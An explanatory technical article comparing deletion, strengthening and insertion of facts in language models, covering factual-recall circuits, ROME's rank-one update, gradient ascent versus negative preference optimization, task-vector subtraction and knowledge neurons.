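# Deleting, strengthening and inserting knowledge in language models: are they the same operation?

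## How a language model stores a fact, and what it means to delete, strengthen or insert one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Training on a very large body of text sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes. A trained model given "The capital of France is" will usually continue with "Paris", so something in the weights must link France to its capital, even though training doesn't write facts into a table.

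After training a language model, developers sometimes want to remove dangerous knowledge, make the model give a correct answer more reliably, or insert a new fact, which may be deliberately false. Researchers usually call removing knowledge "unlearning" and adding or altering it "knowledge editing". It is an open question whether deletion, strengthening and insertion are one operation with different targets or different operations that share some mathematics, and the answer depends on what a stored fact is.

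Here, a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). This narrow notion of knowledge leaves out skills and everything that follows from a fact, but an experimenter can measure it.

### From "France" to "Paris"

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, here one per word, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. At one token position, roughly in the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*:

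xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here xˡ is the vector after layer l, called the residual stream, aˡ is what attention adds to it and mˡ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model uses the residual stream at the final position to score every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. One of these is p(Paris | France, capital), or in general p(o|s,r).

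Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head weighs the earlier positions and copies some of their content into the current one. An MLP layer works within a single position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into the same stream, where an MLP layer combines them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In the capital prompt, attention has to move some information from "France" to the next position, "is", where the model predicts the answer.

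Geva and Bastings's team tested when information moves to the last position in two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, by blocking attention between chosen positions. Blocking the path from the subject to the last position in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the path from the remaining words, which express the relation, cut it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. Before the subject's information moves, the stream at the subject's last token comes to encode related words. For "Iron Man", these include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Early MLP layers add most of these words. Zeroing those layers' output lowered the share of subject-related words among the top 50 by about 88%, against less than 30% for attention. Attention then moves the answer to the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the top word in at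 least one attention layer's output there.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced the capital prompt through the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and found somewhat different roles for attention and the MLP layers. Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, carry the country's name to the last position. An MLP layer then pushes the stream away from the direction for "France" and towards the one for "Paris", and the capital overtakes the country for the first time. On this account, the MLP works like a function, get_capital(X), that receives its argument from attention. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), however, found heads in GPT-2 Medium that attend to "France" and write the capital directly.

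The model probably maps France to Paris in both attention heads and late MLP layers. Lv and Chen's team found that the more important of their two heads also maps countries to capitals by itself, though imperfectly. The "relation heads" in *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation, regardless of the country, which helps to explain why wrong capitals also rank high. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) summarize the present view that several mechanisms, spread over the subject, relation and last positions, make contributions that add up. A developer who wants to alter the link between France and Paris therefore has several places to try.

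### MLP layers as memories

Most attempts to alter facts have aimed at the MLP layers, because of a reading of them that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, worked out. An MLP layer consists, in the simplest case, of two weight matrices with a non-linear function f between them. Its output (leaving out constant terms) is a weighted sum:

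m = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

Each key kᵢ is a vector in the first matrix, and the product x·kᵢ measures how well the incoming stream x matches it. Applying f to this product gives the coefficient, f(x·kᵢ). Each value vᵢ is a vector in the second matrix, and the layer adds it to the stream in proportion to the coefficient. In an idealised case, one key would match the stream at "France" and its value would push the prediction towards "Paris".

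The evidence for this reading came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. The researchers sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. For example, a key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the next word of its key's strongest trigger only about 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would produce.

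A fact is also spread across more than one key-value pair. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value in that layer. Attention heads hold facts too. For 30.2% of the answers that attention extracted in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and Bastings's team found a head whose own weights mapped the subject to the answer. The balance between MLP and attention layers may also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that blocking the early MLP layers hurts recall most in GPT and LLaMA models, while in models built on Qwen, blocking early attention layers also does substantial damage. Researchers still use the key-value formula despite these limits, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*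 (2025) starts from it.

The formula also shows how a model could stop producing a fact. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish three possibilities. Training may change the values, the coefficients, or the information that attention moves between tokens. If only the coefficient drops to zero, the value that pushes towards "Paris" is still in the weights but adds nothing.

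### Stored but not produced

Storage is what the weights encode, and access is the computation that brings it to the output. Even a model that nobody has edited can store a fact and fail to output it.

When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers from the model and never got "Volvo Buses", though they did get "Volvo". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is right. The probe had not seen this fact in training, but it put "Volvo Buses" first and ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Across three models and about 1,700 questions,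 7.2% of cases were even more extreme. In these, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, because information can be readable at a position where the model no longer needs it. *MicroLens* (2026) examined a prompt that asks, in effect, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. By layer 25, "Texas" can be read from the residual stream at the last token, but swapping it for "California" there does not change the model's answer, Austin. The same swap at the "Dallas" token changes the answer to Sacramento.

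Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test only behaviour, without probes. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it in at least one setting close to the original text, such as the Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers all four questions about it, two in each direction. For instance, a model may name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked which band first played there. On 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models at the time, encoded 95–98% but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third. Letting such models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

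A cruder measure is whether the right answer is among the model's most likely next words. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of a model that outputs "Seattle" as the capital of Washington state but also gives "Olympia" a high probability. On one dataset in the paper, LLaMA3-8B ranked the right answer first 17.2% of the time and in its top five 57.9% of the time. Some of that gap could come from guessing within the right category, since relation heads make plausible answers more likely whether or not the model has stored the particular fact. The probe and the passage-completion test are therefore better evidence of storage.

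### The operations, defined by their objectives

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, wrote the three operations down as optimisation problems over the same quantity and ran all of them on GPT-J. What they call Fact Erasure looks for weights that minimise p(o|s,r) for a fact the model holds. Fact Amplification maximises the same probability. Error Injection maximises p(o*|s,r) for a different, false object o*. With France as the subject:

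| Operation | What the model holds beforehand | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Paris is the capital | Lower the probability of "Paris" |
| Strengthening | Paris is the capital | Raise the probability of "Paris" |
| Replacement | Paris is the capital | Raise the probability of "Lyon" |

Insertion in the general sense means making a model give an object it did not give before. In a replacement, the model already gives a different object for that subject. The other case is a subject the model stores nothing about, such as a company founded after its training ended. The objective has the same form in both cases. In a replacement, pushing the probability of "Lyon" close to one forces the probability of "Paris" down, because probabilities sum to one, so the change at the output includes something like a deletion. For the new company, the model has no old answer to replace and may have no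 key that responds usefully to the name. Hase and Bansal's team used only facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, so every insertion in their study is a replacement, and their results are little evidence about teaching a model a fact about a subject it stores nothing about.

Deletion differs from the other operations in that its objective specifies what should become unlikely but not what should take its place. Some researchers choose a substitute answer themselves. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) sets "I don't know" as the new target and then applies ordinary editing methods, which turns deletion into a kind of replacement.

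Strengthening a fact raises the probability of the correct answer, which is often well below one even when the model answers correctly. This does not require adding anything to the weights. Lv and Chen's team found that the last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the probability of correct answers, apparently to prevent overconfidence. When they cancelled this effect during the computation, without changing any weights, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

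All these objectives are defined by the model's outputs. A method can meet any of them by changing what the model stores, how it accesses what it stores, or both, and the output probability alone does not show which. The exception is inserting a fact about an unknown subject, which probably requires a change in storage because the model has no stored fact to access. Developers also want the change to hold when the prompt is paraphrased and to leave other facts unchanged.

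Researchers mostly use three families of methods to delete, strengthen or insert facts. Gradient unlearning continues training on the unwanted material with the objective reversed, so each step makes that material less likely; related methods train the model to prefer some other response. Locate-and-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute a small change (in ROME, a rank-one update) to MLP weights in layers that their designers first picked with the help of causal tracing. Synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, trains the model on many generated documents that treat a claim as true.

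Deletion and insertion are hard to compare when they are studied with different methods. Gradient unlearning is a deletion method and SDF is an insertion method, so a difference between a deletion study and an insertion study may come from the method rather than the operation. Experiments that hold the method fixed and change only the objective, as Hase and Bansal's team did, are few but especially useful for this comparison.

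### Four senses of "the same"

The operations could be the same in the sense that they follow the same update rule. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) argues that this is true of editing and unlearning. It treats both as the same constrained optimisation problem, which is to move the model's output towards a target distribution while preserving the rest. For an edit, the target encodes the new fact, and for unlearning it is a neutral distribution that favours no particular answer.

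"The same operation" could also mean that deleting, strengthening and inserting a fact change the same layers, heads or weights. A shared rule does not guarantee this. Gradient training changes whichever weights reduce the loss, and the weights it changes to make "Paris" unlikely may differ from those it would change to make "Paris" more likely.

The operations could also be the same in their internal effect, meaning that strengthening increases what deletion decreases, or that insertion builds the kind of structure that deletion takes apart. Two operations might change the same MLP layer but have different effects within it, with one lowering a coefficient and the other rewriting a value.

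Finally, the operations can be compared by their consequences, meaning how far a change spreads to Lyon, to French geography or to unrelated abilities, and whether it survives further training. Developers may care about these most, and the update rule does not necessarily determine them. If a deletion has only blocked access to a fact, a little more training might restore the answer "Paris", while the same training might gradually erase an inserted fact. Deletion and insertion could therefore share an update rule but differ in how well they last, so each sense of "the same operation" needs its own evidence.

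## The mathematics the three operations share, and where the symmetry ends

ROME is the clearest example of a shared update rule. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, designed it to replace facts, for example to make a model answer "Lyon" instead of "Paris". The formula handles the subject and the desired output separately, so a developer can delete or strengthen a fact by keeping the subject fixed and changing the desired output.

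### The rank-one update

Meng and colleagues put the key-value formula into matrix form. They collect an MLP layer's coefficients into one vector, which they call the key, k. The values become the columns of a matrix W, so the layer's output is the product Wk. Each subject produces its own key, and W works as a memory that returns Wk when the model reads that subject.

Suppose the layer already holds many associations. Put their keys side by side in a matrix K and the matching outputs in a matrix V. ROME assumes that training has found the W that brings WK as close as possible to V in squared error. It then looks for a new matrix W′ that still fits the old pairs as well as it can but returns a chosen output v* exactly for one key k:

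minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v*

The solution takes a few lines. Since W is the best fit to the old pairs, the derivative of its error is zero, which gives WC = VKᵀ. Here C = KKᵀ records which directions the layer's keys commonly use. The constraint adds one term with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier), so W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, or W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The requirement W′k = v* then fixes Λ, and the result is:

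W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix. The row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), determines which keys the change affects. It depends on the subject and on the layer's other keys, but not on the new answer. The column, v* − Wk, is the output the developer wants minus the layer's current output. Deleting, strengthening and replacing the same fact therefore use the same row and differ only in v*.

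To find k, ROME runs the model on the subject after 50 short random prefixes and averages the coefficients at the subject's last token. To find v*, it searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new object, with a penalty for changing the model's continuation of "France is a". The key depends only on the subject, so the new output must also preserve whatever else the layer contributes about France. On 10,000 factual statements, ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the target answers from 22.2% to 99.8%.

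For a deletion or a strengthening, only the search for v* has to change, so that it lowers or raises the probability of "Paris".

### An example with three cities

In a simplified example, a layer has two coefficients and a vocabulary of three answers, Paris, Lyon and Rome. The layer's output serves directly as the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. France has the key k = (1, 0), so it activates only the first value, which is (2, 0, 0). If C is the identity matrix, meaning that the layer's keys use both directions equally, the update simplifies to W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ.

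| Operation on France | v* | Change, v* − Wk | Size of change | p(Paris) | p(Lyon) | p(Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, 0) | – | 0 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Strengthening | (4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Deletion | (0, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Replacement | (0, 4, 0) | (−2, 4, 0) | 4.47 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 |

Strengthening and deletion change the scores by the same amount in opposite directions. The replacement combines the deletion, −2 for Paris, with a write of +4 for Lyon, so the total change has size √(2² + 4²) = 4.47. If the model stores nothing about a subject, the scores start at (0, 0, 0) and an insertion needs only the write.

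The symmetry holds for scores but not for probabilities. A two-point change in score raises the probability of "Paris" by 0.18 in one direction and lowers it by 0.45 in the other, because the starting probability, 0.787, is closer to 1 than to 0.

If we add Italy with the key (0.6, 0.8), its scores are 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second. With a second value of (−1.5, 0, 2.5), Italy's scores are (0, 0, 2) and the model answers "Rome". Every edit to France changes the first value, so Italy's scores shift by 60% of that change.

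| Operation on France | Change to Italy's scores | p(Paris) | p(Lyon) | p(Rome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 |
| Strengthening | (1.2, 0, 0) | 0.284 | 0.085 | 0.631 |
| Deletion | (−1.2, 0, 0) | 0.035 | 0.115 | 0.850 |
| Replacement | (−1.2, 2.4, 0) | 0.016 | 0.589 | 0.395 |

The 60% is the same for all three operations because it comes from the row of the update. The replacement does the most damage because it is the largest change, and it leaves the model naming Lyon as the capital of Italy. The deletion happens to help Italy by weakening a wrong answer, but it would do harm if the second subject's correct answer were also Paris. In a real layer, C⁻¹ reduces this spill by moving the change away from directions that many keys use, but it can't protect a key that closely resembles the one being edited.

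Deletion is also harder in a real model than in this example. Here the layer only supplies capitals, so an all-zero output removes nothing else. In a real model, it would remove everything the layer adds about France, so the developer has to find an output that omits only the capital.

### One objective with different targets

ROME changes one matrix. *KnowledgeSmith* extends the argument to the whole model with a single objective, in which the new weights θ′ minimise

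L_task(θ′; Q⁺) + λ₁ L_pres(θ′; Q⁻) + λ₂ R(θ′, θ)

The first term measures how far the model's answers are from a target distribution q on the prompts Q⁺, whose answers should change, such as "What is the capital of France?" The second penalises any change on the prompts Q⁻, whose answers should stay the same, such as a question about the US president. The third penalises large changes to the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. Editing and unlearning differ only in q. Strengthening, which *KnowledgeSmith* does not cover, fits the same form with a q that puts more probability on "Paris".

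This unification is correct but fairly weak, because almost any procedure that changes some outputs and preserves others fits the formula, whatever it does to the weights. The formula also requires someone to specify q. For an edit, the developer chooses the new answer. For a deletion, a neutral q is easy to define with three cities, but giving every token in a real vocabulary equal probability would produce gibberish. In *KnowledgeSmith*'s experiments, the unlearning method trains the model towards a rewritten fact, so it is closer to replacement than to deletion.

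*Editing as Unlearning* uses a refusal as its target, which is more practical. The argument for this is that a model that has really lost a fact should respond as it does to questions about things it never saw, and developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance of those. In the paper's notation, an edit requires the answer to a question x to satisfy f(x) = y*, whereas a deletion requires only f(x) ≠ y, where y is the old answer. Treating the refusal as an "empty" answer, ∅, turns the second condition into f(x) = ∅, which has the same form as the first. With this target, some editing methods are competitive with dedicated unlearning methods.

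One difference remains even in this formulation, because many deletions can share a single refusal while each replacement needs its own answer. The paper therefore joins several questions into one and edits the model to answer the combined question with one refusal, which lets ROME and MEMIT handle longer lists of deletions than they otherwise could.

The argument's weakness is that a refusal also has to be written into the model. Adding "I don't know" as a fourth possible answer in the three-city example would turn the deletion into a replacement, with −2 for Paris and a write for the refusal. A model might learn to refuse the question and still hold the fact. It is also doubtful that a model that never learned the fact would refuse. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared several deletion methods on questions about invented authors. Methods that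 trained the model to say "I don't know" also made it say so in reply to commonsense questions. The researchers consider such answers tolerable if the aim is only to stop unwanted output, but not if the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the data.

### Raising and lowering a probability by gradient training

Gradient training needs no target answer for a deletion, because it can push the old answer down. Let s be the score of "Paris" and p its probability. To strengthen the fact, training minimises −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), so each step raises the score in proportion to 1 − p. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of gradient unlearning, reverses the sign and minimises log p, so each step lowers the score in proportion to 1 − p.

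At any given p, the two pushes are equal and opposite. The symmetry ends as training continues, because the pushes move p in opposite directions. Strengthening moves p towards one, where 1 − p vanishes and training slows down by itself. Deletion by gradient ascent moves p towards zero, so 1 − p approaches its maximum and the push is strongest when almost nothing is left to delete. In the example, the downward push is 0.213 at the start, 0.667 when "Paris" is no more likely than the other cities, and 0.99 when its probability has fallen to 1%.

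Strengthening technically has no end point either, since a score can always go higher. But its loss, −log p, can't fall below zero, and the score grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Deletion by gradient ascent minimizes log p, which has no lower limit, and the score eventually drops by a nearly constant amount at every step. These steps also change weights that other facts use, as with Italy above.

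Zhang and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic collapse". They demonstrated it on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictitious authors and 20 question-answer pairs about each. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on all the authors and used gradient ascent to make it forget some of them. When the target was 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the goal at the sixth step and then got much worse. When the target was 5%, the model's general performance quickly fell to zero and its output turned into gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right moment to stop varied between cases without a clear pattern.

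Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. NPO drops the preferred responses and treats the material to forget as rejected. If p₀ is the probability before the deletion began, the loss for one example is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive number that the developer sets. This loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), which equals one at the start and shrinks towards zero once p is far below p₀. With β = 1, the push on the score of "Paris" becomes:

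| p(Paris) | Push under gradient ascent | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.787 (start) | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.397 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.025 |

As β approaches zero, NPO's weight stays close to one and the method turns back into gradient ascent. For logistic regression, a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters move away from their starting point linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. Strengthening also produces logarithmic movement, so NPO restores much of the symmetry between deleting and strengthening. However, NPO needs an added weight to slow the movement, while the ordinary training loss slows it without one.

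On TOFU, the researchers counted a deletion as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model trained without the forgotten authors. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO and its variants passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with further training on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's general ability. The extra training also improved the forgetting, up to a point. The researchers suspect that this training preserves the sentence patterns of good answers while NPO removes the specific facts.

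NPO doesn't prevent all the damage from successive deletions. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, used NPO with retained data to remove five parts of TOFU in sequence. The model had already partly forgotten the later parts before they were deleted, and deleting them then reduced its general ability more than deleting the same parts from the original model did. A fixed unlearning strength is evidently too much for a fact that earlier deletions have weakened.

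### The missing target

Slowing the push down doesn't determine where it should stop. Most unlearning research defines the ideal result as the model that the same training would have produced without the unwanted data. In TOFU, researchers can observe this ideal because the authors are invented and training a second model without the texts about some of them takes little compute. For France and Paris, repeating the original training without every text that mentions the capital would take too much compute. A model trained that way might name Lyon, or it might still answer Paris because so many texts about France mention the city. The equal probabilities in the three-city example are a convenient choice, and nobody knows whether they match what such a model would give.

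The trained model and the data to delete may not contain enough information to work out what retraining without that data would produce. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove this for several simple learning algorithms. One is a learner that looks at positive examples on a number line and stores only the leftmost. It stores 3 whether the positive examples are at 3 and 5 or at 3 and 9. If the example at 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. A deletion method that sees only the model and the deleted example receives the same input in both cases, so it can't give the right result for both.

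The proof covers small, idealised learners, and a large language model keeps far more of its training data than one boundary point. Still, the proof identifies a difference between deletion and insertion. A developer who inserts "Lyon" chooses the correct output, but the correct output after a deletion depends on the rest of the training data, which gradient ascent on the unwanted material alone does not use.

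Insertion has a milder version of the same problem. The developer specifies the answer to the direct question and can check the model's output against it, but doesn't specify everything that should follow from that answer. In *KnowledgeSmith*'s example, if Lyon becomes the capital of France, the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in France's capital should become false.

### The same vector with the opposite sign

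A more direct test of the symmetry is to strengthen something, record how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the original model. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this technique. They fine-tune a model on a task and define the task vector as the difference in weights:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

The new model has the weights θ(original) + λτ, where τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Training only minimises the loss, which has a lower bound, so this procedure avoids the runaway behaviour of gradient ascent. Wuerkaixi and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression, it converges while gradient ascent does not.

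In early experiments, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, and subtracting the task vector lowered it to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs but drove perplexity above ten billion, and a random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The task vector's effect therefore depends on its direction, and reversing that direction reverses the change in behaviour.

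Ilharco and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In its largest version, subtracting task vectors lowered average accuracy on eight image-classification tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Fine-tuning on the same tasks, which is equivalent to adding the vectors, raised accuracy on those tasks but also lowered ImageNet accuracy, to 72.6%.

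In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) offer one explanation for why such arithmetic works. They mixed the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting point and found that the mixed model's activations at each layer were close to the same mixture of the two models' activations. Between the two models, then, changing the weights changes the activations almost linearly, much as in the three-city example. If the relationship were linear everywhere, reversing a vector would exactly reverse its effect on the activations. But the finding concerns mixtures between two trained models, whereas subtraction moves to the far side of the original model, where no training has taken place.

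Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured what happens as the subtraction gets stronger. They worked with image classifiers built from CLIP and similar models, so their results concern skills such as reading digits or recognising traffic signs and do not directly test facts in language models. They also did not scale raw weight differences in this sweep. They measured how fine-tuning changes the match between images and text labels, computed a linear operator that reproduces this change, and built it into the model's last layer with a minus sign and a strength λ. When each model supplied its own operator, average accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

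| Strength λ | Removed task (58.3% before) | CIFAR-100 control (77.0% before) | ImageNet control (71.5% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −24.8 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 1 | −36.3 | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| 2 | −46.7 | −11.8 | −17.1 |
| 4 | −52.6 | −35.2 | −44.1 |

The deletion is selective up to a strength of about one. Beyond that, scores on the control tasks soon fall about as fast as on the removed task, and later much faster. Raising the strength from 2 to 4 lowers the score on the removed task by another 6 points, but it also lowers CIFAR-100 by 23 points and ImageNet by 27. Park and Cho attribute this to the objective having no term for what the model should preserve, so nothing limits the damage once the removed task is mostly gone.

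Too much strengthening also does damage. In a separate sweep, adding single operators taken from other models raised accuracy on the target task by 19.6 points at strength 0.5, 21.8 at strength 1 and 20.7 at strength 2, while the drop in ImageNet accuracy grew from 1.3 to 16.8 points. The two sweeps cover different sets of models, so the sizes of their effects are not strictly comparable. But as strength increases, target accuracy peaks and then declines when the operator is added, whereas it keeps falling when the operator is subtracted. A developer who watches only target accuracy could therefore tell when to stop strengthening, but not when to stop deleting.

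The same paper also compares the two using raw weight differences, which is closer to the original test. Fine-tuning on one task lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 7.1 points on average across four models and eight tasks. Subtracting the weight change at full strength lowered it by 13.4 points. If the effects were opposites, the subtraction would have raised accuracy.

There is less evidence on task vectors for language models, and most of it concerns broad behaviour. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) lists toxic and biased text as the usual targets and says it is still unknown whether subtraction guarantees forgetting. Another survey, *SoK* (2025), says subtraction works in theory when the task to forget is unrelated to the retained tasks or contradicts them. Individual facts often don't meet this condition because they are closely related to other facts the model should keep, as the capital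 of France is. Some newer methods therefore do more than flip the sign. One method described in *SoK* fine-tunes several models with different settings and subtracts only the weight changes that have the same sign in all of them. *Unmerge* (2026) instead learns a vector for the unwanted data, chosen so that after subtraction the model behaves as if it had been trained on the retained data alone.

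## Whether the three operations act on the same parts of the network

With ROME, deletion, strengthening and replacement all change the same weight matrix, because the developer picks the layer in advance. This overlap is therefore not evidence about where the model stores the fact, or whether each operation works best in the same place. Researchers have mostly studied these questions by first locating a fact, sometimes down to a few neurons, and then intervening there.

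### Knowledge neurons

In the key-value picture of an MLP layer, a neuron is one key together with its value, and the neuron's activation multiplies that value. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. They phrased each of 27,738 facts in several ways, such as "The capital of Ireland is ____".

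To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w̄ in small steps and added up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here P′ is the slope of P with respect to the neuron's activation. If nothing else changes, the score equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is the probability lost by switching the neuron off. For each phrasing, the researchers selected the neurons that scored at least 20% of the highest score, then kept only those that most phrasings had in common, to filter out neurons that respond to the wording. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864 in the model, and most were in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none.

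Setting the activation of a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31.17%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. Changing the same few neurons can therefore weaken or strengthen a fact, which is some of the most direct evidence that deletion and strengthening can act on the same part of the network.

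Doubling a neuron's activation is a more informative test than removing the neuron. The score already measures what the model loses without a neuron, so removal is almost guaranteed to lower the answer's probability, whereas doubling takes the activation outside the range used for scoring. Both interventions change only activations, not weights, so they affect access to knowledge rather than its storage. Removal lowers the probability by only 29%, so other parts of the network must also support the answer.

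Dai and colleagues also tried changing the weights. To replace a fact, they edited the value v of each of about four neurons:

v′ = v − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are the model's vectors for the old and new answers. As in the three-city example, the replacement combines a subtraction with a larger write. The model's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

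"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tested deletion on whole relations instead of single facts. For each relation, it set to zero the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the relation's facts. For places of birth, this raised perplexity by 106.6% on the deleted relation and by 1.1% on other relations. For work locations, the increases were 141.2% and 10.1%. These results can't be used to judge whether deletion or replacement works better at a fact's neurons, because the deletion trials targeted relations, the replacement trials targeted single facts, and the two changed different numbers of neurons. The higher perplexity shows only that the right answers became less likely.

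### Problems with knowledge neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" had to agree with a noun, and found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears more often with plural ones, so the neuron seems to reflect how often words appear together rather than a rule of grammar.

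Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, which they think should not be called "knowledge". If a fact is just a triple, a pattern of word use might be enough to store it. But their result does show that the search finds neurons that influence the probability of a word, whatever the reason.

The neurons' influence is also often too small to change the model's answer. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, the paper cites an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. ROME produced the new answer far more reliably, but the edit did not carry over to the reversed statement. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the prompt began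 with "Ottawa".

Another problem is that different phrasings of a fact often lead to different neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) searched separately for each phrasing and calculated the share of all the neurons found that appeared for more than one phrasing. This share should be high if a fact has a fixed location. In one of their models, "has the position of" and "holds the position of" led to different neurons for the fact that Christoph Ahlhaus was a mayor.

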